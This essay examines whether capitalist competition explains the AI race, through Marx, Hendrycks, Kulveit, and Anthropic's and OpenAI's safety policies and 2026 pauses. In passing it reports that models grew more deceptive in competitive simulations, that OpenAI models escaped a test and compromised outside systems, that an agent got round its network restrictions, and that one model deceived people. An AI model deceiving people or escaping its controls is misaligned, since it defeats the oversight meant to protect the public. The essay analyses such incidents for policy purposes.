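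Competitive traps may also affect the AI models themselves. *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), a post on the blog Language Log, discusses simulations in which models that got better at winning sales, votes or attention online also became more deceptive. Votes aren't for sale, so the result suggests that competing for an audience's approval, and not only for money, can make a competitor more deceptive, at least in a simulation.

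### Races among companies and armies

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applied this way of thinking in a general survey of AI dangers soon after ChatGPT started the public race. It named four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, careless organisations, AIs that escape control, and the AI race, which it called an "environmental/structural" cause. Companies in the race put profits before safety and replace workers, while armies hand decisions to machines because people are too slow to keep up.

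In their military example, a leader thinks that giving advanced AI control of weapons brings a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that refusing brings a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose that victory is worth 1, defeat D and extinction 0, and that the weapons guarantee victory if they stay under control and cause extinction if they don't. Using them is then worth 0.9, and refusing is worth 0.01 + 0.99D. Refusing is better only if D is above about 0.9, which means that losing the war is almost as good as winning it. If refusing brought an even chance of defeat instead, D would still have to be above 0.8.

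Now suppose both countries reason this way and either one's weapons could destroy everybody. If the two risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe rises to 19 per cent, and one country still loses the war.

The example is much more persuasive for armies than for companies. A defeated country may lose its independence and many of its people, whereas a lab's managers would survive its bankruptcy, so D should be high for them. Hendrycks and colleagues put both races under one heading, but a company would need a much stronger fear of losing, or a much lower estimate of the danger, to accept such a risk.

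### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which no machine rebels and no capability arrives suddenly. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
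3. As AI takes over the work, people lose much of this influence.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The damage spreads. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay to shape laws and opinion, which makes them richer.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people can end up permanently unable to command resources, perhaps even enough to stay alive.

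Coffee illustrates the second step. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it mostly for their own benefit, and their customers can pay because they also have jobs. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did the work, income would by default stop going mainly to workers, and producers would have less reason to supply what workers want.

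Competition drives the third step. A firm that insists on human supervision will make slower and worse decisions than one that hands control to AI, and may fail. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits needs its citizens' consent less. Ideas compete too, and those that machines spread easily could crowd out those that are good for people.

Like Ganz, Kulveit and colleagues mostly explain why organisations would adopt AI, not why labs would race to build it. Marxists could agree with much of the argument, since they have always said that workers have power because capital depends on their labour. They would dispute the first step, because a great many people have never found that the economy served them well. Under Marx's theory of value, only living labour creates surplus value, so an economy with no workers has no profits, and capitalism should break down before automation is complete.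 Kulveit and colleagues instead expect that the economy could keep growing while people became irrelevant to it. Someone who keeps Marx's account of competition but drops his theory of value has no particular reason to think they are wrong about this.

### How the accounts differ

| | What drives the process | Peculiar to capitalism? | Who could change it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marxist account | Capitals that must sell to survive | Yes, in this form | Workers, or a state that binds every firm | Laws for all firms, planned investment or common ownership |
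| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Incentives in competitive settings | No | Legislatures and regulators at home, governments together abroad | Shared norms and institutions |
| Scott Alexander | Any contest that rewards giving up other values | No | Whoever can bind all the contestants | Coordination |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rivalry among firms and among states | No | Mainly governments | Safety rules, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
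| Kulveit and colleagues | Rivalry in markets, politics and culture | No | Citizens, while institutions still need them | Protect and measure human influence |

These accounts differ less in their remedies than in their diagnoses. Hendrycks and colleagues propose public control of general-purpose AI, which most socialists would welcome, without drawing on Marx. All the accounts imply that one lab's good behaviour won't be enough. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that any shared rule needs a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the line, a way to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations. A socialist government would also need all of these to reach an agreement with a foreign rival.

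The accounts disagree most about who could bring about a remedy. Marxists point to workers, who have both an interest in changing the system and the power to do it, because nothing gets made if they stop working. Scott Alexander identifies no such group. He describes politics as a trade-off between "discoordination and tyranny", in which anyone strong enough to end every trap might turn out to be Stalin. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping disempowerment. Their third step also weakens the Marxist answer, since a strike loses its force once the employer can replace the strikers with AI. If both are right about where workers' power comes from, a remedy that depends on it has to come before AI can replace them.

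### Is capitalism just one case?

AI safety writers often argue that the capitalist competition Marxists describe is one case of a wider problem. They cite the Soviet Union's record, and point out that even a communist world government would contain researchers and officials who competed for funds and prestige and might cut corners to get them.

That is plausible, but this sort of rivalry doesn't always push technology forward. Soviet ministries fighting over resources helped stop Viktor Glushkov's computer network. A ministry couldn't win another's customers by building a better network, so it had less to gain from building one and good reason to obstruct a rival's. Firms can take customers from one another, which makes markets unusually good at turning rivalry into new products.

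An older Marxist reply is that talk of "competition in general" presents a historical arrangement as a law of nature. Engels made this point in an 1875 letter, where he accused followers of Darwin of a conjuring trick. He said they had taken the economists' idea of competition from English society and applied it to nature, then applied it back to society as proof that people must always live that way. Scott Alexander compares markets to evolution in much the same way, likening bankrupt companies to extinct species.

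The best version of this reply comes from Robert Brenner and Ellen Meiksins Wood, who studied farming before industrialization. Many English tenants paid market rents and could lose their land to a neighbour who farmed more productively and offered more. French peasants often had secure rights to their plots, and although they also sold produce, they could feed themselves in a year when they sold little. Both groups had competitors, but on this account only the English tenants had to keep improving their farming. Historians still argue about how well the account fits the evidence. If it is right, competition compels people to accumulate only when their living depends on winning.

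The reply works well against the idea that rivalry always leads to a race, but less well against Dafoe, who claims only that a group without some useful technology will suffer when a stronger group has it. Their neighbours' better farming did not endanger the French peasants, but an invading army with better guns would have.

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), Sanders and Schneier try to distinguish the problems caused by the technology from those caused by capitalism. They quote the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". A model that mixes up facts has a technological problem. But if a medical practice buys an AI assistant, its managers can give each doctor more time with patients, or give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. The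 choice depends on market incentives, and the same assistant could be used for either.

They also apply this to the AI race, arguing that labs keep retraining models at the largest possible scale because of market incentives, not because the technology requires it. They want AI companies to pay their environmental costs, pay more tax, and owe duties to people besides their main shareholders. They also want stronger antitrust enforcement, which fits badly with the theory of competitive accumulation because breaking up large firms creates more of the rivals that force each lab to hurry. Antitrust enforcement makes sense if the main problem with capitalism is concentrated power.

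Sanders and Schneier don't want to slow AI down. They think China's success with open models shows that a pledge to scale back would be futile. This argument rests on rivalry between countries, so it would apply just as much to a socialist America. Their division between technological and commercial problems also leaves out the cases that most worry AI safety researchers, which involve both. For example, a lab might skip three months of testing for commercial reasons, miss a technological flaw, and release a model that escapes its control.

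### Public, non-profit and commercial developers

If competition between capitals drives the AI race, a developer with secure public funding should hurry less than a commercial one facing the same rivals. If any kind of rivalry is enough to drive the race, the two should behave alike. Another test is to compare developers under the same kind of ownership, with and without a rival.

There is little evidence from AI developers about whether public or non-profit ownership changes how they behave in a race. Sanders and Schneier give the example of Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions. Its developers trained it on licensed data, using existing public computers and hydroelectric power, and didn't need to make a profit. They behaved differently from the frontier labs, but they weren't racing them, so nobody knows what they would have done with a chance of winning. Sanders and Schneier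 also mention Chinese developers, which do compete near the frontier. But firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies, so they show what effects a different government and a shortage of chips can have, rather than the effects of public ownership. OpenAI in its first years was a non-profit that competed with Google, and it responded to that competition by finding investors.

The sequencing of the human genome was a cleaner test. In the 1990s a consortium of public agencies and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, planned to finish the work in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, later called Celera, that would do it in three years. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding within days, and the consortium soon decided to produce a rough draft first, by the spring of 2000. The consortium had no shareholders and would not have gone bankrupt, but it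 still raced Celera and accepted a less accurate first result.

This favours the general account, with two qualifications. The race began when Celera, a commercial firm, arrived, and the consortium hurried partly because it feared that Celera would control the data. Ownership also changed what each side did with its results. The consortium put its sequences online within a day, while Celera sold access.

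The Manhattan Project is the other comparison. American and British scientists began work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned. Almost everyone else carried on, and they finished the bomb after Germany had surrendered. No firm's profits were at stake and Germany was no longer a rival, so neither kind of competition explains why they kept going. The war against Japan partly explains it, and perhaps so do the momentum of three years' work and curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

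The American pipe industry is a useful comparison for safety. Between 1995 and 2002, nine workers died at plants belonging to McWane, an Alabama company that collected more federal safety violations than its six main competitors combined. One of those competitors, in the same city, belonged to a trust for its employees and was known for treating them well. But most of the others were ordinary businesses that sold the same pipes to the same customers, and they stayed in business without a safety record like McWane's.

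## Voluntary safety commitments under competition

McWane's competitors in pipe making ran safer plants without any agreement among themselves. Firms need an agreement when careful firms would lose too much to careless ones, and the last premise of the Marxist argument is that such restraint fails unless it binds every firm. In a footnote to the chapter on the working day, Marx describes two trades in which employers faced this problem.

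Twenty-six large Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked in 1863 for a law restricting child labour in their trade. They told a government commission that they deplored its evils, but that no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent them. Marx explains that competition from other capitalists kept them from limiting working hours voluntarily. He doesn't mention any attempt to do so, so the petition is evidence of what experienced employers expected, which may differ from what would have happened. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries in 1864.

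Marx added the story of an agreement among Blackburn mill owners to a later edition of *Capital*. When the price of cotton rose, the owners all agreed to shorten working time for a fixed period, which ended around November 1871. The richer owners, who spun cotton as well as weaving it, used the drop in output to expand and made large profits at the expense of the small owners. The small owners then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

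Nobody in this account broke the agreement. It limited hours but not the size of businesses, and the richer owners competed on size. They also had a commercial reason to sign, since expensive cotton made it less profitable to run the mills at full capacity. A voluntary agreement can evidently last its full term when it suits the people who make it, and still leave the weaker ones worse off. Similarly, a lab could keep a promise not to release a model while using the time to train a larger one.

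### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the AI industry's best-known attempt at a firm promise. The company first published it in September 2023 as a set of if-then rules. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place before it went further. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away.

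In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

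Many people believed Anthropic would keep to the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Odysseus. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read the policy.

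By version 2, the policy also had a clause about competitors. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

The company revised smaller rules too. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because, it said, rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model, it decided that ASL-3 security need not withstand sophisticated insiders. These may have been good decisions, but a company that writes its own rules also decides whether its reasons for changing them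 are good enough.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the change was "driven by a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, Anthropic reasoned, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer do useful safety work. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

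On that reasoning, careless developers would still build the dangerous model, and Anthropic would also lose the position that pays for its research. Only the second outcome resembles the problem Marx's mill-owner faces. Anthropic presents both outcomes as risks to the world and does not mention its profits.

Competition was only part of Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic (2026) also says that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended. This ambiguous evidence left the company with a weak case for asking others to act, and the US government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness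 and growth.

Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls the top standard of security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model) "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

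### When Anthropic would wait

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out what the company will do in three competitive situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a comparable cost, or that had probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Version 3.4, from July, was still in force when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

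If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Alternatively, if every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it can do so.

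In the remaining case, a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy with the same effort or less. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

In the appendix, Anthropic promises to wait when no competitor is close enough to overtake it, or when its competitors are also being careful. It makes no promise for a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation the Marxist argument is about. A firm loses least by waiting under the conditions the promise covers, so the appendix is roughly what one would expect from the last premise.

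The promise to match careful competitors still has some value, because a player in an assurance game would behave this way and announcing it gives other labs a reason to show that they are careful. But a single careless lab releases Anthropic from the promise, and Anthropic has to slow down only if it has "strong evidence" about all the others. The company admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a situation applies.

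Anthropic has also redefined "highly capable" twice, in April and July 2026. If AI sped up research enormously but other factors slowed it by as much, overall progress would stay level, and Anthropic would not now count that as a doubling.

Since April the policy has stated more clearly that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic called this change a clarification. Any company is free to pause, so the change adds little beyond a statement of intent.

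The policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to use competition as an excuse. Normally the chief executive and one other officer approve the company's published risk assessment. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the assessment. When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on this claim, it must also report how its precautions compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

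### Other labs' clauses and the White House accord

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its precautions depend on its competitors. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. As in Anthropic's version 2, the strict rule applied by default and could be relaxed only as an exception.

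The same framework requires staff to write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards for review by an internal Safety Advisory Group. This makes it harder to lower a requirement quietly, because staff must explain in writing why the remaining safeguards are good enough.

Google DeepMind was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it described some precautions as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said it might not adopt them unless other organisations did too.

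OpenAI, which is controlled by a non-profit, Anthropic, which has an independent trust, and Google DeepMind, which belongs to one of the world's richest businesses, all included terms that let them depart from their commitments. This supports the idea that it matters little who is in charge. But the labs also learn from one another, and Anthropic takes some credit for the fact that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. Google can hardly have acted from fear of bankruptcy, since it could have afforded to keep any of these promises even if its competitors did not. It may have thought that precautions taken by one company would be futile, or it may have been unwilling to lose ground to competitors.

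In September 2026, six of these companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

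Companies can keep this sort of promise much more easily than a promise to slow down. All six have to pay for auditors, so none falls behind the others by doing so. If they all keep to the accord, that will barely weaken the Marxist prediction, which concerns restraint that weakens a firm's competitive position, but the prediction will look much stronger if even this accord fails.

The Chinese labs didn't sign the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force. That could extend it to other American developers, just as the Factory Acts covered potteries that had never petitioned for them. It could not extend it to Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

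### Did competition force Anthropic's hand?

Anthropic's leaders have openly blamed competition. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism). A week before version 3.0 came out, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei had admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

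But Anthropic was responding to a forecast. It wrote in version 3.0 that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while others carried on. It had implemented ASL-3 alone and "at reasonable costs", and Mowshowitz thinks it was arguably in the lead by then. Marx's employers adopted the new method once they were losing a penny on every article, whereas Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had lost very much by keeping it. Competition here works through incentives, and it leaves more room for judgement than a loss does because people can disagree about a forecast.

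Someone who suspects competition was a pretext can point to the old competitor clause. Version 2 already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival crossed a dangerous threshold without them. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to cross such a threshold before any rival does. A rival that is far behind can't force a lab to do that, but one that is three months behind perhaps can, because it would take the lead during any long delay. Mowshowitz expects other labs' behaviour to become an all-purpose excuse for going ahead.

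The promise's history gives this suspicion some support. When Anthropic made it, the dangerous thresholds were years away, so it required little of the company. Habryka says it benefited the company greatly by making work there more respectable among people worried about AI. Anthropic withdrew the promise as the more demanding levels came closer. A Marxist would expect a firm to behave this way, but so would anyone who distrusts corporate promises.

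However, the company has also asked for laws that would bind it. Anthropic's first Public Benefit Report (2026) lists among the company's aims making AI safety a universal practice "backstopped by law". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside each company, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. An executive who blames competition is at least being consistent when he asks the government to restrain it. The potters similarly asked for legislation in 1863.

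Asking for a law doesn't prove good faith either. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, responded to Amodei's earlier call to slow the frontier by saying that the word "functions like a moat", and Marx's footnote gives that complaint some support. The Staffordshire petitioners owned large potteries, which could probably afford shorter hours better than small ones. In Blackburn, the small owners wanted a nine-hour day to restrain their richer neighbours. Both groups may have hoped that the law would hurt particular competitors more than themselves, but that was no reason for Parliament to leave the children working.

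Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Suppose a careless rival has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic has an independent 2 per cent chance if it continues without the safeguards it wanted. The combined risk is 11.8 per cent. If Anthropic pauses, its 2 per cent disappears, but the rival may become more dangerous because Anthropic is no longer showing it better methods or pressing it to use them. Pausing is safer as long as the rival's risk stays below 11.8 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how much Anthropic makes its rivals safer by staying in the race. That is very hard to measure, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high estimate.

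Any lab that thinks it is a little safer than the rest can reason the same way. If five labs each add a 2 per cent risk and dismiss it as small, the total risk is nearly 10 per cent.

Some defenders of the change give reasons other than competition. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for it inside Anthropic, argues that binding commitments are a mistake when nobody knows enough to choose them well. If he is right, a lab without rivals should avoid them too. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but thinks people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word.

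Expected competition probably explains most of the change. It explains why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause but kept many of its other promises, which the difficulty of testing models explains less well. But Anthropic expected to lose influence over a dangerous technology as well as money, and Marx's theory accounts only for the financial loss.

### Promises that have held

The table compares what several of Anthropic's promises cost it against its competitors with what became of them.

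| Promise | Cost against competitors | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use ASL-3 safeguards on models that could help make weapons | Reasonable, by Anthropic's account | In force since May 2025, with one long lapse |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind | Possibly its place at the frontier | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Staff time and some embarrassment | Reports in February and August 2026 |
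| Get better than outside testers at finding ways round its safeguards by January 2027 | Research effort | Met in October 2026 |
| Let outside evaluators work inside the company | Some secrecy | Under way by November 2026 |

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports the early result on safeguards. The company had set itself the task in February, with only moderate confidence that it would succeed. It held to such goals voluntarily, since version 3.0 describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.

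*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a more serious lapse, in which the company's filters against biological weapons were off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. This broke one of Anthropic's promises, but the company kept its promise to disclose failures by reporting the lapse in its *Risk Report* (2026) for August. Running the filters for contractors as well as customers would presumably have been a small burden compared with a pause. Carelessness therefore seems a better explanation than competitive pressure, although a company in less of a hurry might have noticed the lapse sooner.

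With that exception the record fits the Marxist prediction well, since the promise Anthropic went back on was the one that threatened its position. Its dispute with the US Department of War fits less well. In the same month as version 3.0, Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, even though it stood to lose government business. Mowshowitz credits the company for this, and has more hope for stands that a lab takes now than for promises to take one later. A Marxist could answer that government sales were a small part of Anthropic's revenue and that the refusal pleased its staff and other customers. If so, restraint can be a competitive advantage as well as a disadvantage.

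Amodei thinks competition often pushes AI companies toward responsible practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and his main example is recruitment. When candidates say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand. In Marxist terms, the recruitment example is also competition between capitals, for skilled workers instead of sales.

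This process favours precautions that outsiders can see and rivals can copy without giving up much. A researcher with two job offers can easily check whether a lab publishes risk reports, but not whether it would give up a six-month lead in a crisis. Amodei also says the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, and admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. So a process by which competition encourages safety also gives Anthropic another reason to stay ahead.

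Investors seem less responsive to safety concerns. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a public statement on the risks Anthropic was taking, released the day before the company's shares went on sale. It has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion in the largest offering on record.

Lawsuits may have more effect than voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks also report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. The threat of damages applies to careful and careless labs alike, whether or not they have promised anything, and it can make a lab consider harm to strangers that its customers would ignore. But a company can't pay more than it has, so the threat is least effective against the largest disasters.

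### What would count against the theory

Testing the theory that companies keep cheap promises and break expensive ones requires estimating the cost of each promise beforehand. Otherwise, it is easy to call any promise a company has kept cheap. The price of a new capability can fall by two-thirds in its first three months, so a promise to hold back a finished model for that long is clearly expensive.

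The strongest evidence against the Marxist explanation would be several labs keeping safety commitments that no law or government order required, even as they lost customers to careless rivals. A single case would be weaker evidence, particularly at a company whose founders can outvote everyone else, since Marx allowed that individuals could rise above their circumstances. The evidence would be stronger if the labs that kept their commitments depended on outside investors and survived.

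The theory would also be weakened if labs dropped expensive promises when no competitor was close, because profit or ambition would then explain the change better than rivalry. If labs broke cheap promises as often as expensive ones, that would suggest bad management. The theory also predicts that labs with rich parent companies will keep expensive promises longer than labs that depend on investors' money, because they have less to fear. Google DeepMind has a rich parent, yet it made some of its precautions conditional on other labs' actions a year before Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, which counts slightly against the theory.

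When version 3.0 came out, Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to go ahead almost regardless, but promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company also planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January. If Anthropic keeps holding its models back after competitors release better ones, the Marxist prediction will have failed in the case that seemed to suit it best.

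## Pauses and binding limits

In the year leading up to Anthropic's delay, OpenAI stopped some of its work more than once. Each stop tests the last premise of the Marxist argument, that one lab achieves little by holding back alone, though most of the stops were narrower than headlines suggested.

### What stopped in 2026

The first pause followed an accident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It tightened security around the model and told the White House that the release would be late, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model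 citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reports that for two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so competitors apparently heard of it only after it ended. The new security rules had brought "great cost and delays", and monitoring took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

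Anthropic didn't join in. A few days earlier it had said that its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both labs were slowing some releases but "neither is stopping". By 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) appeared, the large run had restarted and Astra was nearly ready for release.

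A smaller incident on 20 September led to another pause. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper, an agent that was supposed to look up information got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its newest models, and abandoned the training run in which the incident happened. It resumed training on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. ChatGPT and the service for developers ran normally throughout, so OpenAI kept selling its existing products during the eleven-day pause in developing new ones.

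On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model had fallen short in alignment tests, reportedly because it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

| Lab and date announced | What stopped | For how long | What carried on |
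|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Anthropic's training |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs at OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 25 September | Training, testing and tool use for its newest models | 20 September to 1 October | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Work on its successor |
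| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | From November to January at least | Sales, and research on existing models |

OpenAI's two general pauses in training lasted 25 days altogether. With open-weight models about three months behind, OpenAI could lose 25 days and stay well ahead of them, though perhaps not ahead of Anthropic.

### What the heads of the labs said

Lab leaders talked about slowing down but stopped little of their own work. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose a restraint they couldn't manage alone.

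The following weekend, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

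Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so the Axios headline on 13 September, "AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes", was premature. An executive could endorse his whole plan without cancelling any training runs. The plan had three steps, and Anthropic took only one of them alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. That makes promises easier to check but doesn't slow development. The other two steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination among governments.

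Anthropic did postpone some work in November. Eadicicco described the delay as a pause in releases, but the dates applied to pretraining, the first stage of building a model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no particular incident led to the decision and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects.

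Amodei called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But in September he had argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gained "even an extra year or two". Six weeks is about a ninth of a year. The evaluator METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that rate, a lab could stop for six weeks out of every twelve and still improve as fast as it did in 2025.

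### Why they slowed down

Several explanations fit some part of this record, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Competition compels labs less than they claim | Labs stop for long periods and lose little |
| Leaders can afford to wait | Only labs near the front stop |
| A slowdown protects leaders from challengers | Leaders ask for rules that hold others back more than themselves |
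| Firms are preparing for regulation | Voluntary steps resemble proposed laws, and firms want leniency in return |
| Accidents made it costlier to carry on | The lab that had the accident stops, then restarts once it has fixed the fault |
| The restraint is brief and will collapse | Labs restart when a competitor pulls ahead, whether or not they have solved the problem |

Accidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses. Each pause came after one of its models escaped, and the company resumed once it had new controls in place. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but it had fewer incidents and did less in response. According to the Beijing newspaper, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its training environments and paused training it considered inessential.

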